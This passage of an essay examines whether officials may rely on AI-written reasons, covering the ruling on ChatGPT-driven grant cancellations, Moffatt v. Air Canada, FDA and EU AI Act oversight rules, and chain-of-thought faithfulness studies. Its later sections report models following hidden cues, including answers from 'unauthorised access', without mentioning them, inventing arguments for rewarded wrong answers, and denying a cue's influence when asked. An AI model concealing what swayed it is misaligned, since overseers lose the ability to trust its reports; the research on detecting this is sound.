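The government's lawyers wrote, in a passage of their brief that McMahon quotes, that Fox had used ChatGPT only to look at the grant descriptions and highlight how they might relate to DEI. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". McMahon understood the government to mean that ChatGPT had done any sorting by viewpoint, and that the sorting therefore raised no real constitutional problem. It reminded her of a character played by the comedian Flip Wilson, who used to say "The devil made me do it" to excuse her behaviour.

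She replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". The officials had picked the tool, written the prompt and decided that any relation to DEI would count. They had used its answers to justify ending one grant after another. She also found no evidence that either man had meaningfully reviewed whether the reasons made sense. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had let continue after reading ChatGPT's reason and disagreeing with it.

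Choosing the tool and adopting its answers would probably have been enough to make the classifications the government's own. If Fox had carefully read every reason and agreed with it, his responsibility would have been even clearer. The lack of review mattered because it ruled out the argument that a person had exercised independent judgment between ChatGPT's answer and the cancellation.

In the part of the ruling about discrimination, McMahon stated the principle more broadly. AI classifications that the government adopts as part of its official actions are the government's own "for constitutional purposes", and it cannot treat them as the act of an independent third party. She compared the government to lawyers who cite invented cases in court filings, as in *Mata v. Avianca*. Those lawyers could also blame ChatGPT, but most accept their punishment.

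Air Canada had tried something similar two years earlier, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard that the airline's website chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could book a flight and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline did not allow this, according to another page of its website, and it refused the refund. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it awarded Moffatt damages.

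The tribunal also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, since a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another. The airline could not use the same answer as an excuse, because it controlled the chatbot and could have checked what it told people, while Moffatt could only read the answer. An overseer usually has less control than an airline and more than a customer, and a reliance defence may be stronger the closer the overseer's position is to the customer's. Fox, who designed the whole procedure, was much closer to the airline.

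McMahon's principle is harder to apply when nobody knows what influenced the model. Her ruling lists three ways the government can violate equal protection: classifying people expressly by race, applying a neutral rule in an intentionally discriminatory way, and adopting a policy that has unequal effects and a discriminatory purpose. She put the grants in the first category because the search terms and the written reasons named protected groups. Suppose a system gave weight to applicants' ethnicity but its explanations mentioned only their income, and the officials didn't know. The decisions would still be the government's, but the applicants might struggle to prove an express classification or a discriminatory purpose.

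### What careful review could not have fixed

A reliance defence excuses someone who took reasonable care, but the grant holders did not have to prove that anyone was careless. McMahon ruled for them on three grounds. The government had penalised private speech for its viewpoint and its association with the previous administration, it had discriminated by race, sex and other protected traits, and DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants.

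If Fox had defined DEI precisely, read every application and tested ChatGPT's answers against those of experienced staff, the whaling museum and the house in Albany would have come off the DEI list. But even with a more accurate list, the government would still have been withdrawing grants because it disliked the ideas in them. As McMahon put it, "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct."

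Reviewing ChatGPT's answers would have been much more useful if the criterion had been lawful. The law requires grantees to submit financial and project reports, and failing to file one is a permitted reason for cancelling a grant. If an agency used a model to find missing reports, an official could compare each result with the file and correct the errors. An official who did this but missed an error could make a serious argument for being excused. In the humanities cancellations, "this project is about Black history" was not a permitted reason even when it was true.

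Better checking would not have given DOGE authority either. Congress gave responsibility for the grants to the agency's chair, and McMahon found that McDonald had not really made the decisions. Fox and Cavanaugh had overruled him, and when he gave evidence he could not explain why some grants survived. She called his name on the notices "a fig leaf". If an organisation puts a person in charge of approving an AI's decisions, a court may ask whether that person could actually have said no.

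The case gives little direct guidance on when an individual may rely on an AI, because the plaintiffs sued the officials in their official capacities and McMahon awarded no damages. She declared the cancellations unlawful, ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same grounds. Her order did not require immediate payment. If someone had sued Fox personally for damages, the court would also have had to consider qualified immunity, a doctrine that protects US officials unless they violated clearly established law.

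The judge also left undecided the claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires a federal agency to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its actions. That claim would have come closest to testing the reasons themselves, because a court might have asked whether a one-sentence answer about plastics could ever justify ending a grant. But recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful whether her court could hear such claims about grants, and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds.

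A reliance defence would probably have failed even if the case had been only about carelessness. The officials had no evidence that ChatGPT was good at this task, and they gave it a brief summary of each project although the full applications were available. They also had specific warnings, since the staff had rated all of these grants "N/A" and McDonald had told Fox that some of the reasons did not support cancellation. A company director who ignored that much contrary internal advice would have trouble showing good faith.

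The government appealed on July 6, 2026, one day before the deadline, according to the American Council of Learned Societies. The council told grantees to keep applying for reinstatement because the government still had to comply with the ruling during the appeal. The plaintiffs have a separate appeal about the closure of NEH offices and programmes, an issue McMahon had removed from the case in 2025.

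The government's appeal may not settle who is responsible for an AI's reasons. Its lawyers had argued that disputes over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court that hears claims for money against the United States. If the appeals judges accept that argument, they could overturn the ruling without mentioning ChatGPT. They could also uphold it solely because DOGE lacked authority, a ground that would apply whether Fox had used a chatbot, a keyword search or his own reading of the files.

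## Laws that expect overseers to review an AI's reasons: US medical software and EU rules

The officials who cancelled the humanities grants decided for themselves how closely to read ChatGPT's reasons. Some laws give overseers less discretion. In the United States, certain medical software is exempt from regulation only if a health professional can review the basis of its advice. The EU's AI Act will require organisations to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems, and EU data protection law already entitles people to learn how an automated system reached a decision about them.

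None of these laws creates a reliance defence, but a court could look to them for guidance when deciding whether an overseer acted reasonably. They differ on whether an explanation has to be true or only open to checking.

### The US exemption for advice a doctor can check

Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device in US law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees such devices and often has to clear or approve them before anyone can sell them. In December 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software has to meet four criteria to qualify:

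1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about a particular patient.

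The FDA does not check the accuracy of exempt software before sale, because the fourth criterion in effect leaves it to the doctor to notice bad advice. A doctor who blamed an exempt program for a wrong prescription would therefore have an awkward defence, since the program is exempt only because doctors are not meant to rely primarily on it. The rule is about products and does not settle malpractice claims, but a patient's lawyer would probably mention it. A doctor who followed FDA-cleared software could at least offer the clearance as evidence that the software was competent.

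In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA explains how it interprets the criteria. An earlier version from 2022 drew criticism, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA issued the current text on January 29, 2026, about three weeks after the version it replaced. The guidance is not binding, and developers may take a different approach if doctors can still review the basis for the software's advice.

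The FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, the software or its labelling state the program's purpose, intended users and intended patients. It should identify the medical information the program needs and explain why that information is relevant. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and give enough detail about the data and clinical studies for a doctor to judge whether the results apply to her patients. The program's output should include relevant facts about the individual patient and point out anything missing or unexpected in the data. The FDA warns against information overload and wants the most important details to come first.

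The FDA also considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the advice. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can be exempt from regulation, unlike one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The 2022 guidance treated urgency mainly as a problem under the third criterion, as National Law Review explains. It fits better under the fourth, since an explanation can't serve as a safeguard if nobody has time to read it. An overseer with only a few minutes for each file has a similar problem, even if no single file is urgent.

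The FDA's main worry about urgent decisions is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the software gave no prompt. Written reasons can help only with the first mistake, because if a program misses a dangerous drug interaction, no warning appears and the doctor has no reasons to review.

The 2026 guidance also makes the exemption more useful to developers of AI systems. The FDA still considers that software giving one specific answer fails the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A doctor who sees a single recommendation has no list of treatments to compare, so the reasons given with it may be all that prompts her to think about alternatives.

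### Whether a model-written rationale would be enough

Suppose a language model recommends an antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia, citing a guideline and noting that she was in hospital last month and has recently taken a different antibiotic. The doctor can check both facts in the patient's record and read the guideline. This covers much of what the FDA wants in the output, since its guidance mentions matching a patient's data to a guideline's criteria as one way of showing the logic. The FDA also lists AI among the methods a developer may describe, so using a language model does not in itself rule out the exemption.

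The developer has to supply the rest of the information, about training data and clinical testing, because the model cannot. If a doctor asks the model how well it performs on patients over 80, its answer is worth little without a study behind it, for the same reason that ChatGPT's assurance about the *Varghese* case was worth little. A company that builds its product on another firm's general-purpose model may not know what was in the training data. It could still test the finished product on patients like the doctor's, and the results would probably be more useful to her than details of the training data.

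It is less clear whether the "basis" of a recommendation means what supports it or what caused it. A doctor can independently review a guideline, which suggests that a good justification is enough. But under the guidance, the software should also identify the inputs it used and show "how the logic was applied for the patient", which are facts about what the software did. Suppose the model recommended a cheaper antibiotic because a note in the record mentioned that the patient had no insurance, and its rationale left this out. The doctor could confirm that the guideline allows the drug without learning that cost influenced the choice.

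Read literally, the guidance would rule out that rationale because it omits an input the model used, but the FDA could not discover the omission by reading the rationale. The guidance suggests that some developers test whether doctors can use the information provided. Such a test might not reveal a missing cause either, whereas running the same case with and without the insurance note would reveal it.

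A model-written rationale could therefore be part of a product that meets the fourth criterion, but it would not satisfy the criterion by itself. For many prescriptions, a good justification protects the patient well, because a drug that suits her condition is still suitable even if the model chose it for a bad reason. It protects her less when several drugs are acceptable but one is better for her.

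### Mock jurors and doctors who reject AI advice

The exemption works only if doctors feel free to disagree with the software. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that disagreeing can carry a legal risk. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four scenarios, in which an AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard care and a doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every scenario the doctor's decision harmed the patient, and the participant judged whether the doctor should be liable.

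Doctors who accepted the AI's advice to give standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. Doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting its advice to give nonstandard care and giving the standard treatment instead. Legal scholars had argued that following unusual AI advice would increase liability, but for these participants, an AI's support for an unusual treatment seems to have offset much of the usual advantage of giving standard care.

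Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found a related pressure on radiologists. Their mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the abnormality the radiologist missed. Software that reads scans does not qualify for the exemption because it processes images, so this pressure also exists where the FDA regulates the product.

It is unclear whether the pattern holds outside jury trials. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on this question, focused on legal systems in which court-appointed experts determine liability. An expert who knows the medical literature has less need than a juror to treat the AI's recommendation as a guide to good practice.

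These findings are encouraging for a doctor who followed AI advice, but they are weak evidence about explanations. The 2021 experiment varied the advice and the doctor's response across four scenarios, but did not test whether a doctor fares better after checking the AI's reasons. The participants also judged a written scenario, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and discuss the case. If real jurors behave similarly, cautious doctors have a reason to accept advice they doubt. That would defeat the purpose of having doctors review the advice, and a doctor who disagrees with it would be wise to record why.

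### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Most of the AI Act's oversight rules apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, so it probably covers a system that drafts benefit refusals. Annex I concerns AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act calls the organisation that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it, here the benefits office, its deployer.

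The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The guidelines treat human oversight as a condition of complying with the high-risk rules.

In the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes, *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

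- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, using the tools available;
- override the output or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 does not expressly require a system to give reasons for each output. It mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what overseers might take into account. A provider could argue that a model's written reasons are such a tool, but if those reasons regularly omitted what determined the output, overseers would misread the output and the provider would struggle to show that it had enabled them to interpret it correctly.

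For most systems, the article requires that overseers be able to check the output, but not that they actually check it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border control. Two people can check a match directly by looking at the photographs, but two people who read the same AI-written reasons for a benefit refusal could both miss the fraud marker.

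The duty on automation bias is hard to apply. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and working context as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be difficult to enforce. Their criticism is fair, because a provider can display a warning on every screen, but only the benefits office can decide how much time its staff have for each claim.

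Awareness training could also weaken an officer's defence. An officer whose employer has taught them that people trust AI output too readily can hardly claim to have been unaware of the risk. Like the general warnings that accompany chatbots, such training would make it harder to excuse an officer who checked nothing.

Article 26 also requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they use a system according to its instructions, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The acting chair of the humanities agency, whose recommendation the cost-cutting officials rejected, would have lacked the necessary authority. An untrained or overruled overseer might use Article 26 to argue that the employer was at fault. This could affect who bears the blame, but it would not show that trusting the explanation was reasonable.

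A broader training duty in the Act is now weaker. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, and need only support the development of that knowledge. The separate competence requirement in Article 26 applies to people who oversee high-risk systems.

### When these duties apply

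As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Article | Who has the duty | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Provider | December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems; August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems |
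| 26, use and staffing | Deployer | The same dates as Article 14 |
| 86, explanations to affected people | Deployer | August 2, 2026, under the general rule |

The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. A benefits office that keeps its present system unchanged might therefore have more than three years before the oversight rules apply to it.

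*Article 86* lets a person ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of a system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article excludes systems for critical infrastructure, and other laws can create further exceptions.

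In the benefits example, the office would have to tell the claimant that an AI system drafted the refusal and an officer signed it. Whether it would also have to mention the fraud marker depends on what counts as a main element. The officer considered only the bank deposits when signing, but the system would have approved the claim without the marker. If the explanation covered only the officer's reasoning, the claimant would argue about her deposits without knowing about the marker. The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that Article 86 must let people challenge AI decisions effectively, which favours including the marker.

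Article 86 seems to apply from August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date, though this is open to argument. The 2026 amendment postponed parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Holistic AI's *Article 113* lists the general date and its exceptions. A manual on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the same date before the postponement.

A deployer could raise two objections. First, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk will not apply until December 2027. Second, the exception for older systems refers to the whole Act, so it may release deployers of those systems from Article 86. If so, hardly any system in use today would be subject to the article. Claimants can answer that the legislators listed the provisions they wanted to postpone and did not include Article 86. Until a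 court settles the point, an office would be unwise to assume it can ignore requests for explanations.

### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*: the procedure actually applied

EU data protection law already applies, and its case law addresses the truth of explanations more clearly. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people affected by certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

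A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked how, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. Dun & Bradstreet gave her no further information, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already complied. CK then took the case to Vienna's administrative court.

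That court noticed that the company's information seemed false. The score it had given CK suggested that her credit was very good, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. An expert appointed by the court thought CK should receive her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the system assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the company should also list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

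The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can determine whether the decision was actually based on it. The court feared that companies could otherwise give false information, which would make the right useless.

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company had to tell her, concisely and intelligibly, how it had reached the real result, why that result differed from the score it had given her, and which of her personal data the system had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step would be enough, because most people could not follow them. The system's complexity did not excuse the company from explaining it.

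The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. In such a dispute, the company must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access if granting it would reveal a business secret.

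### Whether the ruling requires a faithful explanation

In substance it does, because of the word "actually". Suppose Dun & Bradstreet had truthfully told CK that she had missed several payments, which was a good reason to refuse her, but its system had rejected her because of her address. The company would have justified the refusal without explaining the procedure it actually applied. The German plausibility check could not distinguish such a justification from an explanation of the procedure.

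Under the CJEU's standard, a company can comply by correctly describing which data affected the result and how. The explanation does not have to be faithful to the model's internal workings in the way researchers look for. The benefits claimant could be told, "The system would have approved your claim without the fraud marker," which is short, understandable and true. The AI's three sentences about her deposits would not be enough, because they omit personal data that determined the outcome.

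To find this out, the office should run the claim several times with the marker and several times without it, since a single comparison could mislead. Refusals in 19 of 20 runs with the marker and 1 of 20 without it would be strong evidence that the marker mattered. Deciding what to vary is difficult, however. A scoring formula might have only ten inputs, but a claimant's file may contain hundreds of details, and the model could have reacted to a combination of them.

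The ruling does less to help people check whether an explanation is true. Although the Vienna court had asked about this directly, the CJEU did not require the company to provide the expert's list of comparison scores. It dealt separately with a person's right to check that their data are correct, and never said that the person must be able to confirm the explanation. CK had reason to be suspicious because the refusal did not fit a very good score. A claimant who receives a false reason that fits the decision has no such reason to doubt it. Data protection authorities can demand the information they need to investigate, but someone first has to suspect a problem.

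The right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws heavily on it. A benefits office's decisions may therefore still count as solely automated if an officer signs almost every draft, but probably not if the officer seriously examines each claim. A claimant whose claim was seriously examined might then have no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). Article 86 of the AI Act would become important for that claimant, because it covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI's output.

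Both rights are against the organisation, so neither makes the officer personally responsible for a false explanation. They also do not entitle the officer to assume that the reasons on the screen are true. But an office that tests its system to answer claimants honestly will also learn which details change the outcome. If it tells its officers that fraud markers often lead to refusals, they will know to check the file for one before they sign.

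## Hint experiments: do models say what swayed them?

A benefits office can learn whether a fraud marker changed the outcome of a claim by rerunning the claim with and without it. In hint experiments, researchers add a cue to a prompt, see whether it changes the model's answer, and then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. If explanations usually mention such cues, an overseer has some reason to rely on them. Otherwise, an explanation may leave out the fact that would have made the overseer look further.

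### How the experiment works

1. The researchers ask a model a question, usually a multiple-choice one, and record its answer.
2. They ask the question again with a cue added, such as a sentence saying that a professor favours option C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the answer moved to the option the cue pointed to.
4. They count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the cue.

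The acknowledgement rate is the share of answers changed by the cue whose explanations mention it. If the cue changes 300 answers out of 1,000, and 75 of those 300 explanations mention it, the rate is 25%. The rate excludes the other 700 answers because the cue didn't change them, so there was no influence to report.

Because researchers add the hint themselves in these experiments, they know what led the model to change its answer, except in the few cases where the answer would have changed anyway. With an ordinary question, nobody knows for certain what led a model to its answer.

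Miles Turpin and three colleagues introduced the hint experiment design in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they arranged example questions so that the answers followed a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority figure. The models' answers shifted systematically, but their explanations did not mention these hints.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on two reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before they answer. Some cues were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated an answer, or a line of fake metadata containing it. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, which included the answer and left the model to decide whether to use it.

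Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where the model had used it, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. For the group of cues that included the unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

The traces that left out the cue were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to save space. A long explanation is therefore not a sign of candour. The researchers also gave Claude more training on hard mathematics and coding problems, hoping it would rely more on its written reasoning and report it better. Claude acknowledged the cue more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

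In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a cue pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time. Often they invented an argument for the wrong answer instead. When a model was asked which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and the cue pointed to fish, it wrote at length about why fish was correct. A reader who knows some medicine would object, but an invented argument would be much harder to notice if the cue had pointed to a debatable answer, and many benefit decisions are debatable.

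Anthropic lists several limits of the experiments: the questions came from quizzes, the cues were contrived, and the models could have answered without writing out any reasoning. On harder tasks, a model might have to write the real reason in the trace to reach its answer.

### Twelve open-weight models

Young tested whether the low rates were limited to those two models. He gave twelve open-weight models 498 questions from two standard tests, asking each question once without a cue and once with each of six kinds of cue, all pointing to a wrong answer. Three were the professor, the metadata and the unauthorised access. For the other three, he told the model that it had chosen the wrong option in an earlier conversation, told it that an automatic grader expected that option, or moved that option to the top of the list. The cues changed 10,276 answers.

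Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge the traces. The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7% by its count, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size made little difference. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, almost double the figure in the Anthropic study. Young gives three likely reasons: his cues were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and his judge may have accepted more kinds of statement as an acknowledgement.

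The rate depends heavily on the counting method. Young's second method accepted any trace that matched a list of phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the rest to a panel of AI judges. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor cue, it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% for the first method. The phrase list detected mentions of the cue, while the first method used Claude Sonnet 4 to assess whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the cue.

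Both measurements are useful to an overseer. Suppose a refusal reads, "The file contains a fraud marker, but the unexplained deposits are sufficient grounds." If the system would have approved the claim without the marker, that sentence is false. A benefits officer who read it would still learn that there was a marker, which the officer in the introduction never did.

### Less of it reaches the final answer

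All these rates describe reasoning traces, which most overseers cannot read. Young also searched both the traces and the final answers for keywords related to each cue. On average, the keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the traces and 28.6% of the answers.

| Model | Traces that acknowledge the cue, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Traces with a keyword | Final answers with a keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
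| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledges hints most often in its reasoning traces, at 89.9%, but is one of the worst models for someone who reads only the answers. An agency that chose it for that score would have chosen badly if its officers saw only the final text. Qwen3.5-27B looks mediocre by its traces, but when a trace mentions the hint, the answer usually does too.

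A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), sorted 10,506 swayed answers by where the keywords appeared. They were in both the trace and the answer in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. These shares varied with the kind of cue. When a model followed the professor, the keywords appeared in both texts in 58.8% of cases. When it used the answer obtained through unauthorised access, they appeared only in the trace in 62.7% of cases.

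This gap may be overstated for two reasons. The keyword lists include ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "pattern", which can easily appear by chance in a trace thousands of words long. The prompt also told the models to select one answer, so a model that replied with a letter and a short comment could count as hiding the cue. A system that has to give reasons for refusing a claim might disclose more. Still, chance matches in the traces cannot explain why none of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 swayed answers contained a keyword.

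### Cues that tend to go unmentioned

Overseers often reveal what they think when they question a model. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested how eleven models responded to this and other cues in December 2025. When the prompt said that a user who is usually correct believed a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 45.5% of the time, more often than with any other cue. They mentioned the user's belief in 43.6% of the trials. If an officer writes "This looks like undeclared income to me, please check", the model may therefore repeat the officer's opinion and give reasons for it.

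Mehta describes such cues in the abstract as the ones models report least, but in the detailed results models mentioned three other kinds less often, including a "high confidence" label at 36.4%, though they also followed those much less. The study's headline figure of 20.7% is the share of all trials in the main experiment's standard condition in which the model mentioned the cue. Those trials include many in which the model ignored the cue and answered correctly, so the figure can't be compared with the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

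Models may also be less likely to acknowledge hints that help them. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave DeepSeek R1 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. It also rechecked its answers less when it had a helpful hint, which suggests that the hint affected its work. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) similarly found acknowledgement rates of 1–3% for leaked answers that improved accuracy.

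Young's cues were all misleading, which may be one reason his rates are higher. Helpful cues are a bigger problem for an overseer. If a system has learned to copy the previous officer's decision, and that decision is usually right, its explanations may never mention the copying, and the current officer will discover it only when the earlier decision was wrong.

How information reaches a model also matters. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also revealed the user's leanings, either in the user's own message or in material returned by a tool (another program the model had called to fetch something). The material was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw emails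 or browsing history from which the model had to infer them.

The standard was stricter than in most hint experiments, because the trace had to include a stated decision to tailor the answer to the user. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the same text arrived through a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. These statements were also less common with raw material than with summaries.

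This experiment is the closest to the officer's situation, because a benefits system would probably get a fraud marker from a database rather than from the officer's message. But the experiment concerned a user's politics rather than an entry in a claimant's record, and a model might report the two differently.

### Asking the model to disclose its influences

To get models to report what influenced them, Mehta instructed them to check each question for hints and state what they found. Acknowledgement rose to 100% in the main experiment and to between 85% and 90% in a later one with more kinds of hint. When models were given the same instruction in another comparison, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% and they followed misleading hints more often.

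Models also seemed to report hints in 68.2% of the questions that contained none. That figure may be too high because Mehta's program searched the responses for words such as "hint" and "I notice", so it could count a model that wrote "I found no hints" as having reported one. The same flaw could inflate the 100% figure.

Gema and colleagues asked models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and say how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the difference between how open models were about cues in the user's message and cues from the tool on seven models, and widened it on four others. On four of the seven, most of the narrowing was not a real improvement, because the models had become less open about cues in the user's message. Merely telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning had little effect in either study.

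Asking the model afterwards is no more dependable. After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. In the main experiment, models followed the hint without mentioning it 382 times. Mehta classes 317 of these cases as denials in the follow-up and 65 as admissions. Yet in the standard condition, 99.4% of responses confirmed noticing the hint. Both results can be right only if most of the denials were about the hint's influence, not its presence. If so, an officer could learn from a follow-up question that the file contains a fraud marker, and then receive a false assurance that the marker made no difference.

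### Claude, GPT and Gemini models in late 2026

Most of these models are old by December 2026 standards, and developers publish little that would update the figures. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose in system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and in published research up to mid-October. None of the three developers publishes results for a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish some results but use different measures, and Google DeepMind does not include such results systematically in its safety reports.

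The results they do disclose are mixed. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning in its Claude models, though less of it in the more powerful ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and its tests suggested lower faithfulness in some scenarios. It also found the model much better at controlling what its trace contains. A model would probably need that ability to hide its reasoning deliberately, though having it does not make the trace false. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, but said its trace remains readable and informative.

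So an overseer who uses these models cannot look up a current acknowledgement rate that is comparable across developers. The benefits office could measure the rate for its own system by adding a fraud marker to 200 old claims that had none, picking out the claims where the decision changed, and counting how many of the written reasons mention the marker. That would be better evidence for a court than any published figure, because it would concern the same system, the same kind of decision and the text the officers read.

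### Ordinary questions without planted cues

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models also give misleading explanations when researchers plant no hints. It uses 4,834 pairs of questions that differ only in the order of two items, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. In each pair, the right answer is yes to one question and no to the other.

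Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly answered no to both questions. Its explanation for the first correctly placed the river in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat in Argentina. Its explanation for the second left out hemispheres and stated that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Each explanation looks passable alone, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards answering no and produced reasons to fit.

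The researchers asked each question ten times. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no across that whole group of questions, and its errors followed that lean. By this measure, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on.

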